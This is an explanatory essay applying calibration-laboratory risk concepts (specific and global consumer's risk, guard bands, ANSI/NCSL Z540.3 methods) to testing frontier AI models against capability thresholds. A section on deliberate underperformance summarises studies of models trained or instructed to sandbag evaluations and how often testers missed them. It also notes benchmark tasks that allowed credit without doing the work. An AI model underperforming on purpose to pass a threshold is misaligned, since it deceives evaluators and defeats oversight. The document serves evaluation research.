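A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate each task's success probability from repeated runs. They start from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, a standard prior for an unknown probability. After r successes in n runs, the parameters become α + r and β + n − r. With a flat prior (α = β = 1), one success in one run gives a wide 95% interval, from 16% to 99%. Ten successes in ten runs narrow it to 72% to almost 100%.

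Repeated runs are expensive, so Kher and colleagues choose the next task to rerun by how much they expect the result to reduce overall uncertainty. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. It made little difference on a benchmark of harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them alike.

The choice of tasks can matter much more. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimates rest on only about 230 tasks, so they are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The choice of curve adds to this uncertainty, since reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models by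 up to 35% and raise their 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, since few tasks are hard enough for them. A blog post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. A 20-hour threshold would lie well inside that interval, so the test could hardly show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Only 19 of the tasks take a human more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

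Grading errors are less well measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes changing or removing tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to get credit without doing the work. Such shortcuts raise scores, while confusing descriptions usually lower them. METR gives no error rate, but its new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, though they also reflect added tasks and new software.

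*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how large such an error can be. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds, the programs that prompt a model, give it tools and manage its work. A software fault stopped some of the Claude models' attempts before they finished. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold is 14 percentage points if those attempts count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out.

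#### What the 3 points contain

Independent errors combine by adding their squares. Suppose the running example's standard uncertainty of 3 points consists of 2.6 points from the choice of tasks, 1.2 from variation between runs and 0.9 from grading:

√(2.6² + 1.2² + 0.9²) ≈ 3.0

Nine runs of the same tasks would reduce the second part from 1.2 to 0.4 and leave the others unchanged, so the total would fall only to 2.8. It would fall to 1 only if each run used fresh tasks and had independent grading errors. A developer who reruns a fixed set of tasks and reports the variation between runs as the test's uncertainty will therefore be much too confident.

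### Errors that only lower the score

Poor prompting, missing tools and a low limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) can all stop a model from showing what it can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the token limit. They gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow, summarised a model's earlier work on a task when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half the attempts the researchers told it whether its answers were correct.

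| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

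The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a tester who kept to the usual budget would have seriously underestimated some models on those two benchmarks but hardly any on SWE-Bench Pro. The bias on one test is therefore a poor predictor of the bias on another.

McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from 71 cybersecurity tasks, on which ten models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so even a test with this many tokens gives only a lower bound on what they can do.

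The bias may also be larger for newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving. Suppose a tester finds that a test understates older models by 3 points, and so corrects a new model's score from 59 to 62. The tester then calculates a specific risk of 32%, but if the bias for the new model is really 5 points, the risk is 55%.

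Starace varied the scaffold instead of the budget, using 139 questions and three attempts for each combination of model and scaffold. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Opus 4.7 once the faulty attempts were left out. Starace had wrongly predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the 28-point gap. Either cause would lead a developer testing a model against a limit to the same underestimate of its capability.

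One could remove this bias on paper by defining true capability as what the model can do with one particular scaffold and one million tokens. But that measurement would be of little use to a regulator worried about an attacker with a better scaffold and ten million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of the computing power used, which at least shows readers how much the result depends on the budget.

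A tester can also give a model too much help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for someone attacking a computer system, who finds out whether each attempt worked, but less so for a user who asks a question because they don't know the answer.

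#### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to see whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right.

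Taylor and colleagues were better at undoing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in all the underperforming models. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made the two kinds harder to tell apart. But to test a model against a capability threshold, the tester doesn't need to know why the score was low, as long as the new score reflects what the model can do.

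The experiment provides little evidence of how common sandbagging is, because the researchers trained the models to do it. Models that underperform without such training may respond differently to the remedy. Taylor and colleagues give no detection rate because they had only ten models, including those from a practice round.

Psychologists have a check for people who fake poor results. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this check to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check can easily miss them.

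### A downward bias of 3 points

Suppose the test in the running example understates every model by 3 points, and its random error is still 3 points. A score of 59 then has the same meaning as a score of 62 on an unbiased test:

- posterior mean: 50 + 0.735 × (62 − 50) ≈ 58.8
- distance to the limit: (60 − 58.8) / 2.57 ≈ 0.46 standard uncertainties
- specific consumer's risk: about 32%

For the global risks, the bias has the same effect as raising the acceptance limit from 60 to 63 on an unbiased test.

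| Downward bias | Specific risk at 59 | Miss rate | Global consumer's risk | Global producer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 30% | 0.68% | 2.7% |
| 3 points | 32% | 64% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 6 points | 66% | 88% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

With a bias of 3 points, the test misses almost two-thirds of the models that are over the limit, but the global consumer's risk is under a cap of 2%. If every model over the limit underperformed enough to pass, the miss rate would be 100% and the global risk only 2.3%.

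The bias benefits developers in the short run. False fails drop from 272 to about 47 per 10,000 models, so a developer has little commercial reason to look for the flaw.

#### Why the usual remedies fall short

A more precise test makes the problem worse if the bias remains. With a standard uncertainty of 1 point and a score of 59, someone unaware of the bias would calculate a specific risk of 8.5%. The actual risk would be 94%, because adding the 3 points to correct for the bias puts the model at about 62, with little uncertainty.

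Guard bands based on random error don't protect against bias either. Under the default rule of ISO 14253-1, which ignores the prior, the highest passing score would be about 55, and a model with that score would have a specific risk of 4.8%. With a bias of 3 points, the risk would be 25%. Widening the guard band by 3 points would offset the bias exactly, but the tester would need to know the size of the bias to do this.

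A tester who only suspects a bias can give it a probability distribution. Carobbi and Pennecchi (2016), in *Bayesian conformity assessment in presence of systematic measurement errors*, allow any joint distribution for the systematic errors. Suppose that before the test, a bias of 3 points and no bias are equally likely. A score of 59 is about two and a half times as likely without the bias, since high scores are rarer on a test that understates everyone. The probability of a bias therefore falls to 28%, and the specific risk is

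0.72 × 9.4% + 0.28 × 32% ≈ 16%

This is better than ignoring the possibility, but the initial 50% is a judgement about the test, and the scores give little evidence for or against it.

### Errors that models share

If a developer tests all its models with the same weak scaffold, all of them may score too low. Testing more models doesn't reveal such an error. In their 2015 paper, Carobbi and Pennecchi model each reading as an item's true value plus an error e that is the same for every item:

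reading = true value + e

After n readings with standard deviation s, the variance of the estimated population mean is

(n − 1)/(n − 3) × s²/n + u²

where u is the standard uncertainty of the shared error. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n.

They apply this to a rule for electrical products, which requires at least 80% confidence that at least 80% of the products are within an emission limit. The average reading must therefore be a certain number of standard deviations below the limit. Without a shared error, this margin falls from 1.51 standard deviations with 5 products to 0.95 with 100. If the uncertainty from a shared error is as large as the standard deviation of the readings, the margin falls only from 2.04 to 1.69.

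For AI models, a shared bias also distorts the prior if the prior comes from earlier scores. Suppose the comparable models have a true average of 50, but the biased test measures it as 47. An evaluator who trusts the test would combine a prior mean of 47 with the new model's score of 59 and calculate a specific risk of about 5%. The real risk is still 32%, so the biased prior leads to a larger underestimate than the correct prior, which gave 9.4%.

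#### Twenty releases

Suppose a developer releases 20 models over several years, each with a 2% chance of being over the limit. The expected number of false passes is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, whether or not the errors are related. The chance of at least one does depend on this. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

At the other extreme, if a single flaw decided all 20 results, there would be a 2% chance that every release was a false pass and a 98% chance that none was.

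The middle column of the table shows a more plausible case. The test method has a 10% chance of being flawed. Each release has an 11% risk if the method is flawed and a 1% risk if it isn't. The average is again 2%.

| False passes among 20 releases | Independent errors | Possible shared flaw | Fully shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 75% | 98% |
| One | 27% | 17% | 0% |
| Two | 5% | 4% | 0% |
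| Three or more | 0.7% | 3.9% | 2% |
| Expected number | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A possible shared flaw makes the developer more likely to have no false passes, but also over five times as likely to have three or more. If each false pass does the same amount of damage, the expected damage is the same in all three columns. The shared flaw is worse if several dangerous models at once would overwhelm the people responding to them.

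If errors are independent, finding one false pass leaves the risk for each of the other 19 models at 2%. If the tests may share a flaw, the same finding raises the probability of that flaw from 10% to 55%, and the risk for each other model from 2% to 6.5%. The developer would then have good reason to retest every model that had passed by the same method.

Small risks add up even without shared errors. To keep the chance of any false pass in 20 independent releases at 2%, each release can have a risk of at most about 0.1%.

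### Several thresholds

A model may have to stay under separate limits for biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It can pass all three tests and still be over one of the limits. JCGM 106 works through only the single-property case but says its concepts extend to several properties.

Chemists have worked out this extension, since a cold medicine, for example, must contain the right amount of each active ingredient. The method is in Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, which two international chemistry bodies sponsored. The guide calls the probability that an accepted item fails to conform in at least one respect the total specific consumer's risk. For three independent risks it is

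R₁ + R₂ + R₃ − R₁R₂ − R₁R₃ − R₂R₃ + R₁R₂R₃

The subtracted terms remove cases that the simple sum counts twice, and the last term restores those removed too often. With a 2% risk on each of the three tests, the total risk is 0.06 − 0.0012 + 0.000008, or about 5.9%. The shorter calculation 1 − 0.98³ gives the same answer. To keep the total at 2%, each test could carry a risk of at most about 0.67%. In the running example, this would lower each acceptance limit from 56.4 to about 55.

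The total global risk is a little lower than this formula gives, because a model that is over the limit in biology may still fail the cybersecurity test. Kuselman and colleagues therefore multiply each global risk by the probability of passing the other tests. In their example, each of three components has a global risk of 5% and a 90% chance of passing. The guide reports a total of 12%, but its formula gives 11.5%.

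If all three AI tests were independent and like the running example, the total global consumer's risk would be 1.8%, compared with 0.68% for one test. The producer's risk, which is the share of all models that are within every limit but fail at least one test, would rise from 2.7% to about 7.6%.

#### Related capabilities

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI models because a model that is unusually good at one kind of difficult task is often good at others. Kuselman and colleagues say the effect of correlation on the total risk is "not easily predictable".

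If the three specific risks really are 2% each, the total is between 2% and 6%. It is 2% if the same models are over all three limits, and 6% if no model is over more than one. The 5.9% for independent risks is therefore close to the worst case.

But correlation can also change the individual risks, because a score on one test is then evidence about the capability another test measures. For example, two capabilities might each have the running example's prior and test, with a correlation of 0.8 between their true values.

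| Scores on the two tests | Total specific risk, unrelated capabilities | Total specific risk, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 and 59 | 18% | 24% |
| 59 and 50 | 9.4% | 2.3% |

In the first row, each high score makes the other more believable. In the second row, the low score suggests that the 59 was partly luck. So an evaluator who treats the tests as unrelated will understate the risk when a model scores close to both limits and overstate it when a model scores close to only one.

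In other materials the correlation can be negative. Pennecchi, Kuselman and Hibbert (2023), in the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, discuss products such as sausages, whose components must add up to 100%, so more of one means less of the others. AI capabilities have no fixed total, and a better training method may raise all of them together.

A bias that affects every test is even more serious. Suppose a model scores 59 on each of three tests of unrelated capabilities. Its total specific risk is 26% if the tests are unbiased, but 69% if the same weak scaffold has lowered all three scores by 3 points.

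### Testing until a model passes

Developers often test a model several times, either by repeating a test or by testing checkpoints, the versions saved during training. This gives a model that is over the limit several chances to pass.

A model with a true capability of 62 has a 25% chance of passing once. If the developer runs the test five times with independent errors and counts any pass as a pass, the chance rises to

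1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

In the running example, the miss rate for all models over the limit rises from 30% to 75%. The global consumer's risk rises from 0.68% to 1.7%, which would still satisfy a 2% cap.

Selective reporting also makes the specific risk misleading. Suppose the developer publishes only the lowest of the five scores, 59. A reader who takes it for the result of a single run will calculate a specific risk of 9.4%. But the other four runs must all have scored higher, which would be unlikely for a model whose true capability was well below 59. Given that 59 is the lowest of five scores, the specific risk is about 70%. The reader cannot tell from the published score that there were other runs.

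The developer could avoid the problem by reporting all five scores, or by fixing the number of attempts in advance and lowering the acceptance limit. With five attempts, a limit of about 57.2 would bring the chance that a model at 62 passes at least once back to 25%. Both remedies require the developer to disclose every attempt.

Checkpoints may differ in true capability, so a developer who releases the checkpoint that passed has selected partly for lower capability and partly for luck. If the checkpoints are almost the same, the selection is nearly all for luck. If the developer tests one checkpoint and releases a later one, the score doesn't measure the released model. Suppose the new model's 59 came from an earlier checkpoint, and further training then added 2 points of true capability. The released model would have a specific risk of 30%, not 9.4%.

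Sometimes a developer can't fix the number of tests in advance because the decision to continue depends on the results so far. A statistical guarantee for a fixed amount of testing no longer holds if the developer keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Cho and Sun's rule for releasing answers addresses this problem for repeated attempts at one task. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses it in the search for new kinds of failure.

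After each test, the developer calculates an upper bound on the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The probability that all of these bounds are correct is at least 1 − α, where the developer chooses α. The developer can therefore check the bound as often as they like and stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

The guarantee covers one system tested on independently drawn tasks, so it doesn't directly apply to a series of checkpoints. It also concerns unseen failures, not a capability score. A similar bound for capability scores would still require every result, including those from failed attempts.

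## Which risk calibration laboratories control

A calibration laboratory compares a customer's instrument with a more accurate reference and often states whether the instrument's errors are within tolerance. Laboratories have argued for decades about whether to control the average risk across such statements or the risk of each one.

Older US standards set a minimum accuracy ratio instead of limiting specific or global risk. According to Deaver and Somppi's *A Study of and Recommendations for Applying the False Acceptance Risk Specification*, a laboratory complied if its reference was at least four times as accurate as the instrument being calibrated. NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010) traces such ratios to a time when calculating the risks was too expensive. NASA objects that a ratio doesn't keep the risk at any particular level, and that the current version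 of the ratio doesn't work for tolerances with only one limit.

### The 2% rule

In 2006 the standard ANSI/NCSL Z540.3 introduced a limit on the risk itself. When a laboratory states that an instrument is within tolerance, clause 5.3 requires "the probability that incorrect acceptance decisions (false accept) will result from calibration tests" to be at most 2%.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 voltmeters a year. If the clause caps the global consumer's risk, the laboratory complies as long as it expects to accept at most 20 that are out of tolerance, even if some of the voltmeters it accepts have a 40% chance of being out of tolerance. If the clause caps the specific consumer's risk, every voltmeter the laboratory accepts must have at most a 2% chance of being out of tolerance.

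Deaver and Somppi report that the clause was "hotly debated" during drafting and can still be interpreted in many ways. It has two exemptions. A customer can agree to do without the statement, and a laboratory automatically complies if the tolerance is at least four times its 95% uncertainty. NASA describes the second exemption as a fallback for when calculating the risk isn't practical.

The standard's 2009 handbook spends more space on this requirement than on any other and offers six methods of compliance. In the terms of JCGM 106, the methods are roughly as follows.

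| Method | What it caps at 2% | What the laboratory must know about earlier instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global consumer's risk | How their errors varied at each point tested |
| 2 | Global consumer's risk | How often whole instruments were in tolerance |
| 3 | Share of accepted instruments that are out of tolerance | As for Method 1 |
| 4 | Specific risk, using a prior | As for Method 1 |
| 5 | Specific risk, ignoring the prior | Nothing |
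| 6 | Global consumer's risk for the worst plausible prior | Nothing |

Method 2 exists because many laboratories record only whether a whole instrument passed. NASA's example is a set of ten gauge blocks, which is in tolerance only if all ten blocks are. If 92% of sets are in tolerance, and the blocks are independent and equally reliable, the rate for each block is 0.92^(1/10), or about 99.2%. A laboratory that used 92% for each block would overstate its risk.

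Deaver and Somppi consider all six methods valid, although the number of instruments a laboratory rejects differs greatly between them. They recommend Method 6 for most laboratories. They argue that Method 5 sets its guard band for the worst single result and so causes too many false rejections. This is a practical objection, and it doesn't settle what the clause means. They also had an interest in the outcome, since both had worked for Fluke, an instrument maker that already used the version of Method 6 they recommend and offered it in its calibration software.

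### Dobbert's guard band

The other well-known version of Method 6 is Dobbert's managed guard band, from the Keysight paper. In place of records of earlier instruments, Dobbert assumes the least favourable ones, and derives the guard band in five steps:

1. Take the ratio r of the tolerance T to the laboratory's 95% uncertainty U.
2. Assume that the instruments' errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, midway between tolerance limits at −T and T. Only its standard deviation is unknown. If a share p of instruments is in tolerance, the standard deviation is T / Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.
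3. Calculate the global consumer's risk for every possible p, without a guard band.
4. Find the p at which this risk is highest.
5. Narrow the acceptance limits until the risk at that p is 2%.

The risk is greatest when a little over 60% of instruments are in tolerance. It is low when nearly all are in tolerance, because there are few bad ones to accept. It is also low when hardly any are, because the errors are then so widely spread that most bad instruments are far outside the limits and easy to catch.

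The first four columns of the table come from Dobbert's results. The last column gives the specific risk, ignoring the prior, for an instrument that measures exactly at the acceptance limit.

| Ratio of tolerance to uncertainty | Worst share in tolerance | Global risk there, no guard band | Guard band, as a share of U | Specific risk at the acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59.6% | 5.4% | 36% | 24% |
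| 2 | 61.5% | 4.2% | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 3.0% | 15% | 38% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 2.3% | 5% | 46% |

At a ratio of four, the worst-case risk without a guard band is 2.3%, so laboratories that the standard exempts at that ratio can slightly exceed its cap.

Dobbert repeated the calculation for 17 ratios and fitted a formula to the results, which spares laboratories the numerical work:

acceptance limit = T − U × (1.04 − e^(0.38 ln r − 0.54))

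Suppose a voltmeter's error must be within 1 millivolt and the laboratory's 95% uncertainty is 0.5 millivolts. The ratio is 2 and the expression in brackets is 0.28, so the laboratory accepts a voltmeter if its measured error is within 0.86 millivolts.

Deaver and Somppi prefer a simpler formula, √(T² − U²), which ILAC also gives as an example of a rule for a 2% global risk. It sets the voltmeter's acceptance limit at 0.87 millivolts, almost the same as Dobbert's, with a worst-case global risk of about 2.1%, slightly over the cap. At a ratio of 1.1, their formula is much stricter and sets the acceptance limit at 42% of the tolerance, compared with 60% under Dobbert's.

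#### What it guarantees

On average, at most 2% of all the instruments tested will be out of tolerance and accepted, however widely the errors vary. The figure is lower for most populations. If 95% of the voltmeters are in tolerance, it is about 0.65%.

A laboratory that knew the 95% figure wouldn't need a guard band, because the global risk under simple acceptance would be only 1.3%. Dobbert's rule doesn't require any records, but it raises the share of voltmeters that are good yet rejected from 4.2% to 8.7%.

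Like any cap on the global risk, this guarantee doesn't cover individual results. In the table, the specific risk at the acceptance limit is at least 24%, and it rises as the laboratory becomes more precise and its guard band narrows.

The guarantee also depends on the errors being centred. Suppose a batch of voltmeters has drifted in one direction, so that their errors average 1 millivolt, the upper tolerance limit, with a standard deviation of 0.25 millivolts. Half of the voltmeters are out of tolerance, and the laboratory will wrongly accept about 6% of the batch, three times the supposed maximum.

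For a tolerance with only one limit, there is no centre to assume, so Zumbrun, Jester and Cenker (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, restrict the method to symmetrical two-sided tolerances. With one limit, the worst prior would be a population in which every item is just over the limit. Under simple acceptance, about half of those items would pass. Reducing the worst-case global risk to 2% would require a guard band 2.05 standard uncertainties wide, which is exactly the band that Method 5 requires. Without any assumption about the population, a cap on the global risk is therefore no more lenient than the same cap on the specific risk.

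### What the stricter reading costs

The voltmeter example shows how much the results depend on how clause 5.3 is interpreted. The table assumes that 95% of the voltmeters are in tolerance and that the laboratory's uncertainty is still half the tolerance. The specific risks take the prior into account.

| Rule | Acceptance limit (millivolts) | Out of tolerance and accepted | In tolerance and rejected | Specific risk at the acceptance limit |
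|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 1.00 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 19% |
| Dobbert's version of Method 6 | 0.86 | 0.65% | 8.7% | 9% |
| Method 4, specific risk at most 2% | 0.67 | 0.17% | 19% | 2% |
| Method 5, specific risk at most 2% | 0.49 | 0.03% | 34% | 0.3% |

Under Method 5, a third of all voltmeters are good ones that the laboratory rejects. Compared with Dobbert's rule, the laboratory rejects about 41 more good voltmeters for each bad one it keeps out of use. This supports Deaver and Somppi's complaint about false rejections, at least for a laboratory with uncertainty this large.

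Method 4 also caps the specific risk at 2%, but causes only slightly more than half as many false rejections. In a case like this one, the errors are centred on zero, so the prior moves the estimate away from the limit. Method 4's guard bands therefore can't be the most aggressive of the six, although Deaver and Somppi describe them that way.

### NASA's preference for the single result

NASA distinguishes two stages at which a laboratory can control its risks. In a process-level analysis, the laboratory calculates the risk before testing, from the expected share of instruments in tolerance and the expected uncertainty. If necessary, it adds a guard band to its written procedure. In a bench-level analysis, it waits for the measured value and calculates the risk of accepting that particular instrument. The technician can act on this risk directly, so the laboratory doesn't need a guard band.

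NASA calls a bench-level analysis Bayesian if it uses a prior, and a confidence level analysis if it does not. If the laboratory has any information about how often such instruments are in tolerance, NASA recommends either a process-level or a Bayesian analysis. It prefers the Bayesian one because it measures the risk more explicitly and helps the technician decide on the spot whether to adjust an instrument.

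For example, a voltmeter with a measured error of 0.9 millivolts passes under simple acceptance. With the prior from the table, its specific risk is 11%. A technician who sees that figure can adjust the voltmeter and measure it again, instead of passing it despite the risk or rejecting it.

NASA would use confidence level analysis only if "absolutely nothing" is known about the share of instruments in tolerance, because in many if not most cases that share affects the risk more than anything else. NASA therefore advises most laboratories against Method 5. Deaver and Somppi do too, but they object to the number of false rejections, while NASA objects to discarding information about the instrument.

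#### Why the literature uses the average over all items

"False accept risk" usually means the unconditional risk, a share of all tested items, rather than the conditional risk, a share of accepted items. NASA says this is because nobody developed the conditional risk until the late 1970s, when people in the field were already used to the unconditional risk and reluctant to change.

However, the unconditional risk suits the common calibration practice of repairing rejected instruments and returning them. NASA cautions that the simple formula for the conditional risk assumes that rejected instruments aren't corrected. If the laboratory instead repairs every rejected instrument perfectly, the customer gets back everything they sent in, and the only bad instruments are those the laboratory wrongly accepted. The share of returned instruments that are bad therefore equals the unconditional risk.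 If the laboratory scraps the rejected instruments, the conditional risk is the relevant figure.

### Who chooses the rule

In ILAC's view, the recipient of a statement of conformity should choose the rule, unless the law prescribes one. By choosing it, the recipient also takes on the risk of a false acceptance or rejection. This is fair when a factory wants cheap calibration for its own tools, but less fair when a wrong statement would mostly harm people who had no part in choosing the rule, such as a hospital's patients.

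ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires the laboratory to agree on the rule with the customer, unless the specification already contains one. ILAC expects them to agree before any measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. In the voltmeter example, a measured error of 0.8 millivolts passes under Dobbert's rule and fails under Methods 4 and 5. Zumbrun and colleagues warn against customers who wait for the result and then ask for whichever rule passes it.

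The customer's records affect which risk a laboratory can offer. ILAC reports a view that a laboratory with little prior information about an instrument can offer only specific risks. Some customers manage a whole population of instruments. They track how often each instrument model passes, and adjust how often they recalibrate to keep that rate at a target. ILAC says these customers can direct the laboratory to use the global risk.

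UKAS reminds customers that they don't have to ask for a verdict. They can use the measured value and its uncertainty to decide for themselves whether the instrument is good enough. If a customer does want a verdict, the laboratory has to calculate the risk unless the customer supplies the decision rule.

An accredited laboratory cannot ignore uncertainty, even if a customer asks it to. In one of UKAS's examples, a customer makes this request for a test of whether a thread can hold a load of 10 newtons. The laboratory can apply loads with a 95% uncertainty of 0.1 newtons, so it proposes to test the thread at 10.1 newtons. The chance that the actual load is below 10 newtons is then 2.3%, and the customer agrees.

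Regulators sometimes set the guard band themselves. ILAC gives the example of the World Anti-Doping Agency, which adds a band to its threshold based on the largest uncertainty it allows. Every laboratory uses the same band, so an athlete's result doesn't depend on how precise the laboratory is.

Analytical chemists have begun to use the same distinction. Eurachem, a European network of chemistry laboratories, added an annex introducing global and specific risk to the second edition of its guide *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021). When it announced the edition, Eurachem called them important concepts in ILAC's guidelines.

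### Where each choice makes sense

Zumbrun and colleagues recommend controlling the specific risk where a single false acceptance could have serious consequences, as in aerospace or medical devices, and the global risk for routine, high-volume calibration. Several features of routine calibration favour the global risk, but they don't always occur together.

Which risk matters depends partly on the number of similar items. A company that sends in 10,000 voltmeters under Dobbert's rule can expect about 65 bad ones to be accepted, and it can plan for them because the actual number will probably be close to that. The owner of a single voltmeter that measured 0.86 millivolts has a 9% risk that it is bad, and the low average risk across other people's voltmeters doesn't reduce that.

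Records of past calibrations also matter, because they show how often instruments are in tolerance and let the laboratory check whether their errors are centred. Without these records, the laboratory has to calculate the average risk from assumptions. A good history also makes the specific risk easier to control, as the difference between Methods 4 and 5 shows, so it isn't a reason to ignore individual results.

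It also helps if mistakes are easy to correct. An instrument usually comes back for recalibration after a fixed interval, so the laboratory gets a second chance to notice that the instrument is out of tolerance. The owner can then repair or replace it. Zumbrun and colleagues add that a customer may accept a rule without a guard band if later inspections would catch the effects of a bad measurement.

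The consequences of each error largely determine how strict a rule should be. For the voltmeters, moving from Dobbert's rule to Method 5 is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than about 41 times as bad as a false rejection. A false acceptance may well be that bad for an instrument that checks aircraft parts, but it probably isn't for a workshop's spare voltmeter.

A false rejection can be expensive too. ILAC points out that when an instrument fails calibration, its owner has to investigate the products made with it, which can lead to a recall. If the instrument was good, the investigation and any recall were unnecessary. This is another reason for calibration customers to avoid wide guard bands, though it applies much less to new, unused items.

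A laboratory can report when the two rules disagree. Zumbrun and colleagues generally want a plain pass or fail, but suggest that an "Indeterminate Pass" might be justified in rare cases for a result that passes under Method 6 and fails under Method 5, if the laboratory and the customer define the term in advance. ILAC's guidelines already allow a similar "conditional pass". Such results are rare only if the laboratory's measurements are precise. With the uncertainty in the voltmeter example, about 26% of all voltmeters would pass under Method 6 and fail under Method 5.

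## What AI developers and regulators ask for now

Neither Anthropic's safety policy nor the published cybersecurity thresholds of seven other developers, including OpenAI and Google, specify a tolerated probability of a false pass or distinguish specific from global risk. Frontier AI developers do not seem to have reached the question that calibration laboratories argue about, which is whether their 2% limit on that probability applies to each result or to an average.

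### Thresholds in words

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses the lower threshold, called CB-1 in the company's system cards, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

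These are tolerance limits without corresponding acceptance limits. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it thinks frontier developers should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

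For now, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other AI systems. The procedures don't specify how sure any of these people must be that a model is under a threshold.

Nobody can calculate a global consumer's risk without an acceptance limit, because the formula depends on which scores pass. A specific risk requires only the tolerance limit and a probability distribution for the model's capability, so decision-makers could state one even under the present rules, for example by estimating a 10% chance that a new model is over CB-2.

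Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to this, but uses words rather than numbers. In it, the company judges that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". These judgements are about particular models, based on the evidence, so they are closer to specific risks than to an error rate across many releases.

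Verbal probabilities are hard to combine. The "very unlikely" conclusion rests on four supporting claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker judgements can justify a stronger one if they are largely independent, but they support it much less if one mistake could undermine them all. If the probabilities were numbers, a reader could at least work out how much independence the conclusion assumes.

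### When a capability cannot be ruled out

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for its ability to help with biological weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that its "ASL-3" safeguards were designed to prevent, so it released the model with those safeguards. They include security measures against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests.

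This works like a guard band of unspecified width. The evaluators' uncertainty counted against the model, so they didn't have to show that it was over the threshold. ISO 14253-1 treats a supplier the same way, but it also specifies how sure the supplier must be, by default 95%. How sure one must be to "rule out" a capability is open to interpretation, and the table shows how much this matters in the running example, with the prior included.

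| Required probability that the model is under the limit | Highest passing score | Share of all models that fail | New model, score 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60.7 | 3.4% | Passes |
| 90% | 59.1 | 5.9% | Passes |
| 95% | 57.8 | 8.9% | Fails |
| 99% | 55.5 | 17% | Fails |
| 99.9% | 52.8 | 32% | Fails |

Two evaluators could both require ruling out the capability and still disagree about the new model if they require different levels of certainty. For an evaluator who accepts 80% certainty, the acceptance limit is slightly above the threshold.

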